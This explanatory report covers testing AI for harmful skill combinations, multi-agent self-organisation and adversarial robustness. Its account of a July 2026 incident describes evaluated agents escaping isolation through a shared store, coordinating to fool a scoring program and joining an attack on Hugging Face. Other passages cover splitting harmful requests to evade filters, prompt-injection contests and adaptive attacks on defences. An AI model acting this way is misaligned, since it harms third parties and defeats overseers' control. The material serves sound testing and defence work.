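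Other recent tests differ on how accuracy declines. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) proposes that it decays exponentially with the number of steps a problem needs. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) instead reports an abrupt drop beyond a certain complexity and argues that existing benchmarks are too simple to reveal it. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) found sharp drops on nine tasks, at a different level of complexity for each, and GPT-5 Pro stayed accurate at higher complexity than the other models. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), leading models stayed above 50% on multiplication up to eight digits, but every model failed at 15. The decline can be much gentler in other fields. In *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 4.7 points when questions went from three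 linked facts to five.

The mix of questions in a test can hide a decline in accuracy. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tests whether models can tell if a statement follows from a set of rules. As the chains of reasoning got longer, accuracy fell more sharply for statements that followed from the rules than for those that didn't, because the models tended to answer that a statement couldn't be proved. A test of mostly unprovable statements would have overstated their ability on long chains.

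Training on text alone still seems a slow way for models to learn to combine facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested this with questions that gave three people's birth years, said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asked for the birth year of one of those other people. The best models, which had 8 billion parameters and were trained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50%, against 33.3% for guessing. Most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text.

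### Safe parts, harmful combinations

Ramesh and colleagues point out that tests of single abilities can underestimate a model that has learned to combine them, so these tests may also pass a dangerous model. For example, a bank's chatbot may have one tool that changes a customer's address and another that posts a new card. Both can work as intended, but using the first and then the second could send a card to a stranger.

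A person with a harmful aim could also spread the combination over several requests. They could ask a chatbot ordinary-looking questions on different days, or put the questions to different chatbots, so that no single answer would contain anything for a filter to catch.

For this reason, failure on long chains is weaker protection than it looks. A model that can't plan and complete a 50-step task may still do each step when asked, and a person can keep the plan, check the results and repeat any step that went wrong. In Dziri's formula, such a person raises *c*. Testers therefore need to find out both what the model can finish by itself and what it can add to someone else's plan.

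### Testing combinations

The number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty skills form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and 4,845 groups of four. Software testers deal with the same problem through combinatorial testing, which arranges tests in a covering array so that each test covers many combinations. The array below covers every pair of settings for three of the chatbot's features.

| Test | Web search | Customers' documents | Payments |
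|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off |

For any two of the three features, the four tests include off–off, off–on, on–off and on–on. Testing every combination of all three would take eight tests. But none of the four tests turns on all three features, so they would miss a failure that needs all three. Detecting it would require an array that covers groups of three.

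The reduction in tests grows with the number of features. A tutorial by NIST (2019) takes ten effects that can each be on or off, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible tests. The ten effects form 120 groups of three. As Kuhn, a NIST researcher, explains in his slides, each group has eight possible settings, so testing them one at a time would take 960 tests. But a single test sets all ten effects, so it covers one setting of every group. An array published in LogiGear Magazine covers all 960 settings in 13 tests. Twenty factors with five values each make about 95 trillion possible tests, but according to *Combinatorial Testing*, as few as 45 can cover all pairs of values.

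This works well only if most failures depend on a few factors, as they often do in ordinary software. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that a single value caused roughly 40% of the failures in a web server, two values together caused another 30%, and three or fewer accounted for almost 90%. The studies it describes had found no failure that needed seven values together.

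This assumption may well carry over to the software around a model, such as its tools, permissions and filters. It is less safe for the model's own skills, for several reasons:

- **Length.** A long chain can fail because small errors accumulate, without any particular pair or group of three being at fault.
- **Order.** In the experiments by Ramesh and colleagues, models that could apply functions in familiar positions often failed when the positions changed. An ordinary covering array ignores order. Three skills can follow one another in six ways, so 1,140 groups become 6,840 sequences.
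- **Chance.** Unlike most programs, a model may fail only sometimes. If a combination causes harm in 5% of attempts, a tester needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. Repeating 13 tests 59 times takes 767 runs.
- **Definition.** "Payments on" is a clear setting, while "can write persuasively" covers a range of abilities. Two testers could divide the same model's skills into quite different lists, and full coverage of either list would say nothing about a skill that both had left out.

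A prompt that calls on ten skills at once would also be rather strange. If each prompt uses four skills, it covers six pairs, so covering all 190 pairs takes at least 32 prompts. The same prompt covers only four groups of three skills, so covering all 1,140 groups takes at least 285 prompts. An automated test can handle that many, but someone still has to decide what would count as harm in each case.

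### Controls on the whole task

A filter that checks each message separately can miss a harmful combination, so some controls need to cover the whole task. One is to review the full session, including which tools the chatbot used and in what order. This could reveal that an address change came just before a request for a new card. To catch a task spread over several days, the bank would have to link sessions, which means keeping more information about its customers. It still wouldn't see requests made to other companies' chatbots.

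A language model could review the sessions, but it would also have to combine many small pieces of evidence, and it may miss connections in a long session for the same reasons that models fail at long chains. The bank should test the reviewer on sessions as long as the real ones, with the relevant steps far apart.

Limits on combining tools work even if no one notices a pattern. The bank could block new cards for a week after an address change, or require a person's approval for any payment once the chatbot has read a document from outside. This extends least privilege from single tools to sequences of tools. Twenty tools make 380 ordered pairs, few enough for staff to review by hand. There are too many longer sequences for that, so it makes sense to put the strictest limits on the steps that do the damage, such as moving money or releasing personal data, whatever came before them.

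Such limits will also stop some honest customers, including people who have just moved house and need a card. The bank can measure this by replaying ordinary sessions with each limit switched on and counting how many it interrupts.

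## Self-organisation among agents

Skills can combine across agents as well as within one. Agents that share a queue, a market or a file store may develop a division of labour or a joint plan that nobody gave them, and testing each agent alone can miss it.

### Order without a plan

Self-organisation is coordination that arises without being programmed or centrally directed. Suppose a bank runs ten chatbots on one queue of complaints, and after a week three of them handle nearly all the complaints about cards. If the bank's instructions assigned card complaints to those three, the bank programmed the pattern. If a manager, human or AI, assigns each case, the pattern is centrally directed. The chatbots organised themselves only if each chose its own cases, perhaps by reacting to what the others had left in the queue.

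A tester who only watches the queue may not be able to tell which of these happened. It helps to read the instructions and then restart the chatbots several times. A programmed division will come out the same each time, while in a self-organised one a different three may end up with the cards. But getting the same division every time doesn't prove that somebody programmed it, because the model behind all ten chatbots may have a bias that leads every group to the same division.

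### A convention that nobody chose

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied both effects with the naming game, which researchers had already tried on people. A program picks two agents at random, and each chooses a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees the results of its last five games. Its prompt doesn't mention a larger group, so it has no reason to aim for general agreement.

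In groups of 24, agents based on each of four models (three versions of Llama, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) still ended up all using the same letter. All the models except Llama 2, the oldest, reached agreement by the fifteenth round, and groups of up to 200 agents also agreed. The researchers rewarded matching within each pair, so the experiment shows that agents can turn cooperation within pairs into a rule for the whole group, but not that they would look for agreement without a reward.

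Some letters won more often than others, even when single agents had no preference. In one test with only the letters Q and M, an agent with no history chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 choices, which is indistinguishable from a coin toss. By its third game, it chose M 56.3% of the time. Agents nearly always kept a letter that had just matched and switched after a mismatch, but they treated the two letters differently after two mismatches in a row. An agent that had tried M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had tried Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Each group then amplified this bias, because agents that met M more often also succeeded with it more often.

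Ashery and colleagues conclude that isolated agents reveal little about this collective bias. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) goes further, stating that single-agent tests cannot predict what agents do together. That is probably too strong, since Ashery's team traced the bias by giving one agent different histories and recording its next choice. A tester could do the same before running a group, but only in simple cases. With two letters, each game has four possible results, so an agent that remembers five games can have 1,024 different histories, but with ten letters the number rises to ten billion.

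The team also tested how easily a few agents could overturn a convention. They started with a group that had agreed on one letter, then added agents that always used the other. Once they had added enough, the whole group switched. In experiments with people, the threshold has been about 25%. Among the models it ranged from 2% to 67%, and one Llama 3.1 group abandoned its weaker letter without outside pressure.

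The 2% came from Llama 3 in a group of 48, so a single stubborn agent was enough. But those agents remembered only three games instead of five, which may have made them easier to sway, so the range may not come entirely from differences between models. Each group consisted of copies of a single model, paired at random, whereas a real group may mix models, and its members may deal mostly with a few neighbours.

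### Whether a group does more than its members

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looks for synergy, which is information that several parts provide together but not separately. For example, if a staircase lamp has a switch at each end of the stairs, you can't tell whether the lamp is on from the position of one switch, but you can from the positions of both. Synergy is more specific than a group outperforming a single agent, since ten chatbots might clear a queue faster than one simply because there are ten of them.

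In Riedl's experiment, ten agents each propose a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, don't know how many others there are, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 105 and every agent proposes 12, the total is 120. If they all go down by one, the total is 110, and if they do it again, it is 100. The total changes in steps of ten, so it can't reach 105 unless some agents change their numbers while others keep theirs.

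One of Riedl's measures of synergy is

score = *I*(group error now; group error next round) − Σ *I*(agent *k*'s number now; group error next round)

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity helps to predict another. A positive score means that the group's error predicts the next error better than the agents' separate numbers do, even after adding up all their contributions. If several agents carry the same information, the formula subtracts it several times, so it can miss synergy that is really there.

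Riedl ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents and compared their scores with scores from shuffled data. The groups together gave very strong evidence of synergy, but individual groups did not. Only about 3.5% of them were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. Weak evidence from many groups can add up to strong evidence, but a bank that applied this measure to one run of its own chatbots would probably learn nothing.

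A third of the groups got plain instructions, a third got a personality for each agent, and a third got an added instruction to think about what other agents might do. The added instruction made the agents' roles more distinct and the group's behaviour more predictable, but didn't significantly change how often groups won. Synergy and redundancy (agents carrying the same information) predicted success only in combination. That makes sense in this game, where agents need to pursue the same total by making different moves.

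*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) uses Riedl's results to argue that developers should measure synergy before they call a group more than the sum of its parts. But the results come from a single game, and the main measures mostly cover pairs of agents. The finding that one sentence in a prompt changed how a group organised itself may be more useful to testers, because it gives them a reason to retest a group when its prompt changes.

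### How groups fail

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort group failures by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate:

- Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, as when two of the bank's chatbots each leave an urgent complaint for the other.
- Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals. A customer's agent and the bank's agent might keep raising their demands until talks over a refund collapse.
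- Collusion is cooperation where people don't want it, for example between two banks' agents that keep loan rates high.

The same messages can therefore be teamwork between agents at one bank and collusion between agents at two different banks. Testers can't tell which it is from the agents' logs alone; they also need to know what the owners wanted.

Seven risk factors can lead to any of these failures. The examples in the table are invented.

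| Risk factor | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Private information leads to deception or failed cooperation | A borrower's agent hides a debt |
| Network effects | A small change in the agents or their links changes the whole group | One chatbot's wrong summary reaches the other nine through shared notes |
| Selection pressures | Training, or people's choice of agents, favours bad behaviour | The bank keeps the chatbots that close the most cases, and these turn out to dismiss complaints |
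| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to one another in a loop | Two trading agents keep reacting to each other's prices |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make promises that others believe | A customer's agent rejects a fair settlement because the bank's agent might not honour it |
| Emergent agency | Harmless systems together acquire a goal or capability that none has alone | Chatbots that each see part of a customer's file piece together the whole |
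| Multi-agent security | Groups give attackers new openings | An attacker deceives one chatbot, which passes the instruction on |

Fromm bases his whole scheme on feedback loops, but these are only part of one factor in Hammond and colleagues' list. Hammond and colleagues say that their factors may overlap and that the list may be incomplete. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published AI risks, uses the same failures and factors in its entry on groups of agents.

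*Institutional AI* (2026), a study of collusion in simulated markets, reports that Cemri and colleagues (2025) labelled more than 1,600 records of agent groups at work and derived 14 kinds of failure from them, including badly specified tasks and failures to check results. Their list is probably a better guide to everyday breakdowns than Hammond's scheme, but Hammond's scheme also covers strategic behaviour that ordinary records may rarely contain.

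### How far a fault spreads

Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, propose an "Emergent Systemic Risk Horizon", a boundary beyond which a group becomes unstable even though each model in it behaves well by itself. Its position depends on how the agents are connected, how hard their messages and reasoning are to interpret, and how far their goals have drifted apart. Four indicators are supposed to show how close a group is:

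| Indicator | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Contagion velocity | The time an error takes to reach half the agents |
| Misalignment diffusion | The share of agents that adopt a risky behaviour |
| Intent-opacity rate | The share of outputs whose reasons nobody can reconstruct from the logs |
| Goal drift | The gap between the original goal and the group's behaviour after long interaction |

Bisconti and colleagues measured none of these metrics and left the experiments to later work. The definitions also need some revision. Contagion velocity is a time, so a higher value means slower spread, and goal drift has no unit. The accompanying list of risks ranges from pairs of agents to whole systems and places miscoordination and collusion at the whole-system level, although two agents are enough for either.

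Later experiments have measured quantities close to the first two indicators. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), researchers planted a meaningless codeword in groups of five agents and tracked its spread over five rounds, with 20 trials for each pattern of connections. *Contagion Networks* (2026) estimated how much one agent's preferences grew as they passed around a group of three. The growth factor was about 1.39 when all three agents were connected to each other, but the influence faded when they were connected in a chain. This factor works like *g* in the earlier example of electricity prices, where anything above 1 keeps growing. The estimate rests on only four runs, so it is better evidence that the pattern of connections matters than of the size of its effect.

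Extra connections also help, because agents can check one another's work. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) analyses this trade-off. Suppose each agent is right 80% of the time and passes an error to each neighbour with 30% probability.

| Neighbours per agent | Chance that most neighbours are right | New errors from one error, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.3 |
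| 3 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 94% | 1.5 |

Agents check one another best with five neighbours, but each error then produces more than one new error, so errors can spread through the group. The middle column assumes that neighbours make independent mistakes, which may not be true of copies of the same model. The last column assumes that an agent with more neighbours sends more messages. If each agent instead sends a fixed number of messages, extra connections may not make errors spread faster.

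### The message board of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research later examined the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another in a software store they all used. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

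Many of the tasks were impossible. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with one of these tasks posted a request for help, and three hours later 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The next morning a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. It took over the first agent's notes and started handing out work, mostly on ways to fool the test's scoring program. While active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work from it directly or indirectly. Nobody at OpenAI had appointed it, so the group had developed central coordinators on its own.

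Conventions appeared much as they had in the naming game. One agent set up a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first, set one up because the board had become cluttered, and this time others copied it. Agents also named an "owner" for each shared resource and could call a "hold" or a "veto". When one owner fell silent, another agent checked how long the group had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and took over only when nobody objected. These rules didn't always work. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a riskier plan and then went ahead.

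After one agent posted under another's name by mistake, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of 13 July at least 19 agents had published keys for this, but at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Agents often worked for the group to their own detriment. Some that had nearly used up their budgets ran experiments that could ruin their own tasks, because the results would help others, and recruiters pressured those that hesitated. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused because it judged the activity malicious.

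The agents also misjudged their main problem. They assumed that the scoring program would check the record of each run and reject a dishonest answer. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have passed with an answer they had worked out within hours. Bisconti and colleagues call this kind of shared error false consensus and expect it in groups of similar models. About 95% of these agents were copies of one unreleased research model.

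This is the largest case of self-organisation described here, but training may explain part of the agents' behaviour. An OpenAI researcher noted that they had learned in training to collaborate in some situations. The investigators had six days and more than a thousand very long records, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The message counts are probably more reliable than the accounts of why agents acted as they did.

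Cisco labels the incident reward hacking and excessive agency. These terms cover what each agent did, but not the fact that hundreds did it together. In Hammond's scheme, the incident is closest to collusion, although the agents weren't competitors. Emergent agency also fits as a risk factor, because the investigators think a single agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved some of what the group did.

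### Testing a group

To find out what interaction adds, a tester can run one agent alone, then several that can't communicate, then several that can. A failure that occurs only in the last case comes from the interaction. The tester can then vary the group itself:

- Size. In more than 7,000 preliminary games with groups of three to 15, Riedl found that each extra agent cut the odds of success by about 8%. At 15 agents the odds were therefore little more than a third of those at three.
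- Connections. A chain, a hub with spokes and a fully connected group can spread the same error at different speeds.
- Mix of models. A group of identical agents may agree too easily, and a rule that is stable with one model may collapse with another.

With three settings for each of these, there are 27 combinations, but a covering array includes every pair of settings in nine.

The next test is to plant one faulty agent. It needn't do anything harmful:

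1. Give one chatbot a false but harmless belief, for example that complaints about parking need a reference number ending in 7.
2. Let the group work normally, and record which chatbots repeat or act on the belief, and when.
3. Note how long it takes to reach half of them, and how many it reaches in the end.
4. Correct the original chatbot, and check whether the others recover.
5. Repeat with two faulty chatbots, then more, until the whole group adopts the belief.

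Step 4 tests Bisconti and colleagues' claim that, beyond their horizon, correcting individual agents no longer restores the group. Step 5 finds the threshold that Ashery and colleagues measured.

The tester should count groups rather than agents, because agents in one group influence one another. Twenty runs of five agents give 20 observations, not 100. If the belief never takes over in 20 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. Running each of the nine combinations 20 times would take 180 runs for every number of faulty agents, so it makes sense to start with the group the bank plans to use.

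Removing a channel shows whether the agents depend on it, but the tester also has to check whether they replace it. For example, agents at OpenAI had used a message board in June. On 6 July, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the software store, which erased the old messages but still let agents write new ones. New agents started on 7 July and had their own boards by the following day.

### Controls on a group

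The test results suggest which controls to use.

| Test result | Control |
|---|---|
| Failures begin above a certain size | Limit how many agents share a workspace |
| A planted error spreads widely | Cut connections, limit each agent's messages, or check entries before they reach shared notes |
| A few agents can overturn a rule | Enforce the rule in software instead of relying on the agents to keep it |
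| Agents replace a channel that the tester removed | Give each agent its own copy of shared services, and watch for unexpected writing |
| Harm appears only when agents interact | Monitor the group as a whole, with the power to stop all of it |

Monitoring each agent separately can miss activity that is obvious when the agents are viewed together. At OpenAI, a security investigation began only after the agents' heavy use of the software store caused an outage on 4 July. An alarm based on how many agents write to the same place might have gone off sooner. The new board would also have been easy to notice, because 53 agents posted there in three hours when none should have.

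Stopping the agents that coordinate a group may not be enough to stop the group. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at once for unknown reasons, including all 11 that the investigators' analysis had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. Activity fell sharply, but so many other agents stopped at the same time that the effect of losing the coordinators is unknown. By 13 July another agent was coordinating work, and later agents found the board and copied its signed messages. It is safer to stop the whole group and close the channel before restarting any agent.

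An AI overseer can watch far more messages than a person can, but it may miss the same problems as the agents it watches. Bisconti and colleagues therefore recommend several different overseers with separate powers. They also propose building rules into the group, so that agents judge one another's conduct and revise their norms as they go. They call this Institutional AI, and offer no evidence yet that it works. Rules that agents maintain among themselves can make a group more orderly without making it safer. The agents on the message board developed owners, vetoes and signatures, and used them to run a forbidden project more smoothly.

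*Institutional AI* describes a list by Idowu and colleagues (2026) of measures against collusion that people already use with one another, including penalties, audits, and leniency for those who report a scheme. An agent like the one that refused to join the attack might use a reporting line. Penalties are harder to apply because it may be unclear which agent is to blame, and an agent can change its identity. It can also be hard to tell harmful collusion from useful cooperation. The bank can avoid some of these arguments by deciding in advance which agents may exchange what. Any other exchange then counts as a failure, even if the messages look harmless.

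## Adversarial brittleness

One deceived agent can sometimes mislead a whole group, so it matters how brittle a single model is when an opponent chooses its inputs. This brittleness differs from ordinary error and from trouble with unfamiliar data.

Suppose a bank uses a program to read the amounts on cheques. An ordinary error would be misreading a hurried 7 as a 1, which might happen on two cheques in a thousand. If the bank began accepting cheques from a country where people write 1 with a long upstroke, the program would make more mistakes because the handwriting was unfamiliar. Adversarial brittleness concerns errors that someone causes deliberately. A fraudster with a copy of the program could try different sets of faint marks until it read £100 as £700.

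More varied handwriting in the training data would help with hurried 7s and foreign 1s, but it would help less against the fraudster, who looks for whatever mistakes remain. To check whether the program is simply sensitive to dirt, a tester can add random marks as faint as the fraudster's and see whether the reading changes.

### Many tiny changes

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. They always found one that was hard to see. AlexNet, an image classifier, labelled a series of slightly altered photographs as ostriches. In a test on handwritten digits, 51% of the answers were still correct when random noise was so heavy that people could hardly read the digits. Changes chosen to mislead the network were about a sixteenth as strong, and none of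 the answers were correct.

Images altered to fool one network often fooled others too, including networks trained on different data. In one set of tests, the share of these images that also fooled a second model ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of models. An attacker can therefore develop altered images on one model and use them against another.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain the effect with a linear classifier. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it answers "7" if the total is above zero and "1" otherwise. To turn a 1 into a 7, an attacker slightly brightens every pixel with a positive weight and darkens every pixel with a negative one. If each of *n* pixels changes by *ε*, and the average size of a weight is *m*, then

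change in the total = *ε* × *m* × *n*

Random changes mostly cancel out, and typically move the total by only *ε* × *m* × √*n* if the weights are all about the same size. The table uses *ε* = 0.01, or 1% of the brightness range, and *m* = 0.1.

| Pixels | Effect of chosen changes | Typical effect of random changes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

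If an ordinary 1 scores −5 in a 10,000-pixel image, chosen changes of 1% per pixel are enough to make the classifier label it a 7, but random changes of the same size almost never do so. In a real classifier, ordinary scores may also grow with the number of pixels, so the table may exaggerate the effect of image size, but chosen changes still shift the score more than random ones.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Changes chosen to mislead the classifier raised the error rate to 99%. The changes were visible, since they shifted pixels by a quarter of the brightness range, but people could still read the digits. Deep networks are not linear as a whole, but developers build them largely from parts that behave almost linearly, because such parts are easier to train.

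Training on altered images cut one type of network's error rate on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training with random noise of the same size left the rate at 86% or more. However, the improved network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was 81%, so a bank whose staff checked only low-confidence readings would miss many of them.

### Useful patterns that people miss

The linear example shows how small changes add up, but it doesn't explain why a network gives any weight to patterns that people can't see. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that it does so because the patterns help it predict labels. Training rewards correct labels, and a faint texture that usually appears in images of cats can be as good a clue as ears.

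They define a feature as any number *f*(*x*) computed from an image *x*. If the correct label *y* is either +1 or −1, a feature is

- useful if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is above zero
- robust if that average stays above zero after an opponent has made the most damaging small change allowed to each image.

A useful feature that isn't robust helps on ordinary images, but an opponent can reverse it. To find out whether networks rely on such features, Ilyas and colleagues ran the following experiment:

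1. They took an image of, say, a dog and altered it slightly, so that a trained network called it a cat.
2. They labelled the altered image "cat", although a person would still see a dog.
3. They trained a new network on a large set of these images, with the wrong labels chosen at random.
4. They tested the new network on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of object, the new network scored 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. It must have learned mainly from the faint changes, and what it learned also worked on unaltered pictures. A little information from the visible objects may have leaked into the training labels. But the network still scored 43.7% in a second version, where the right label determined the wrong one (every dog became a cat, for instance), so relying on the visible objects would have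 produced wrong answers.

This also explains why the same altered image can fool several networks, since networks trained on similar pictures tend to find the same patterns. But it doesn't cover every case. Ilyas and colleagues accept that there may be other causes, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit a blind spot in one set of weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) questions how alien the patterns are, suggesting that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers.

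If Ilyas and colleagues are right, training a network to ignore fragile clues may make it less brittle but also less accurate on ordinary images.

### Whether brittleness is emergent

The weakness that lets a classifier mistake a bus for an ostrich is an unintended result of training that rewards correct answers on ordinary images without accounting for an opponent. It is also a property of the whole system. In the linear example, each pixel changes the total by about 0.001, and no single weight causes the error.

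However, even small linear classifiers are brittle, so brittleness does not first appear at scale and can't be an emergent ability as Wei and colleagues define one. It is also arguably a lack of robustness rather than a new behaviour. And more than a decade after the first results, researchers expect to find it in any new classifier.

The point about scale answers only the narrower question. The bridge comparison is weaker than it looks, because an attacker can often choose which mistake the network makes, not just cause it to fail. It therefore seems reasonable to call brittleness emergent in a deep network, where testers have to search for the failures, but less reasonable in a linear classifier, where anyone who knows the weights can calculate the damaging change with simple arithmetic.

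### A Go program and its weak opponents

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether brittleness disappears when a system is good enough at its task. They used KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, and trained an opponent only to beat a fixed copy of it. The opponent could query KataGo's network but could not see its weights.

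The first opponent the researchers trained won by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind, which ended the game. A simple rule against passing too early stopped this, and the opponent lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. The researchers then trained another opponent against the patched program. This one learned to get KataGo to build a ring of stones, which the opponent then captured.

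This second opponent won 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which it was much stronger than the best human players. Training the opponent took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The opponent lost to amateurs, so its wins came from exploiting a mistake that KataGo reliably made rather than from playing Go well. Examining more positions helped KataGo only partly. At ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a high-end home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

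KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring of stones. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited either weakness. Years of heavy use can therefore fail to reveal weaknesses that a deliberate search finds.

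KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training, and the opponent almost stopped winning. After further training, the opponent won 47% of games against a patched version of KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then examined three defences more thoroughly.

| Defence | Games lost to the original opponent | Games lost to an opponent trained against the defence |
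|---|---|---|
| Training on positions from known attacks | None | 92% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | Few | 90% |
| A different type of network, the vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% |

The amount of search varied, so the rows are not a ranking. After the nine rounds, for example, the loss rate was only 42% when the program examined 65,536 positions per move. Even then, the opponent had been trained with about a quarter as much computation as the program.

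Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, and people find them all about equally easy to handle. The program had learned to recognise particular rings but not rings in general. This is discouraging because Go should be a favourable case. The program is far better than any human, and its opponent can only make legal moves.

The defences did increase the computation needed for an attack. One new opponent won 81% of games when the nine-round program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a much larger collection of attacks might work. The obstacle is the computation needed to find attacks, which in their nine rounds was 18 times the amount used to learn to defend against them.

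### Attacks on language models and agents

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) presents the largest public evidence on agents, from a competition that Gray Swan AI ran in March and April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute and other sponsors. Participants tried to make agents break their own rules in simulated jobs, such as by getting an agent working as a medical clerk to reveal another patient's records. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later contest limited to indirect attacks, in which the attacker puts instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page.

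| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 272,000 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |

The similar rates don't show that agents' robustness stayed the same over the year, since the models, tasks and rules all differed. A rate per attempt also depends on how many poor attempts people make. Participants in 2025 could try several times in a session, and they succeeded in 12.7% of sessions. Indirect attacks succeeded much more often than direct ones, at 27.1% against 5.7%. This matters for the bank because its chatbot reads letters and emails from strangers, which could contain indirect attacks.

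With enough attempts, participants in the 2025 contest got every model to break every type of rule they targeted. The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks, including on models that were not in the contest. Within ten tries per scenario, most models broke nearly all the rules.

The organisers found only a limited relation between a model's robustness and its size or ability. GPT-4.5, which they describe as about ten times the size of GPT-4o, was not correspondingly harder to attack. Extra reasoning time made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust and made almost no difference to o3-mini. Dziemian and colleagues also found a weak correlation between capability and robustness. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was both highly capable and highly vulnerable.

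Controlled comparisons within a model family give mixed results. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), larger models resisted attack better on some classification tasks but not on others, although larger Qwen2.5 chat models were steadily more robust on a separate test of harmful requests. Attack success rose smoothly with the amount of computation the attacker used. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters that score other models' answers. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and one type of attack worked better as the models grew. Size may help, but a bank that replaces its chatbot with a larger one can't assume that the new one is safer, especially as larger models also learn more readily from examples in a prompt.

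Attacks can transfer between models. In 2025, attacks that beat the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones too. But not all attacks transfer. Dziemian and colleagues list 95 that succeeded against Qwen but against none of the closed models.

### Testing with attackers who know the defence

Average accuracy says little about any of this, because it weights each input by how often it occurs. If *p*(*x*) is the probability that an ordinary customer sends the request *x*, then

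average error = Σ *p*(*x*) × error(*x*)

worst-case error = the largest error(*x*) for any *x* that an attacker can send

Suppose one request in 100,000 makes the chatbot reveal a stranger's balance. A test of 1,000 random requests would find no failures 99% of the time, and the bank could truthfully report an accuracy of 99.999%. But a fraudster who finds one such request can send it every day.

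The same problem affects tests of defences. A filter built to block last year's attacks will score very well on those attacks, but that doesn't show it will block new ones. People in computer security instead assume that the attacker knows how a defence works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks adapted to each one. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original reports for most of them gave attack success rates near zero.

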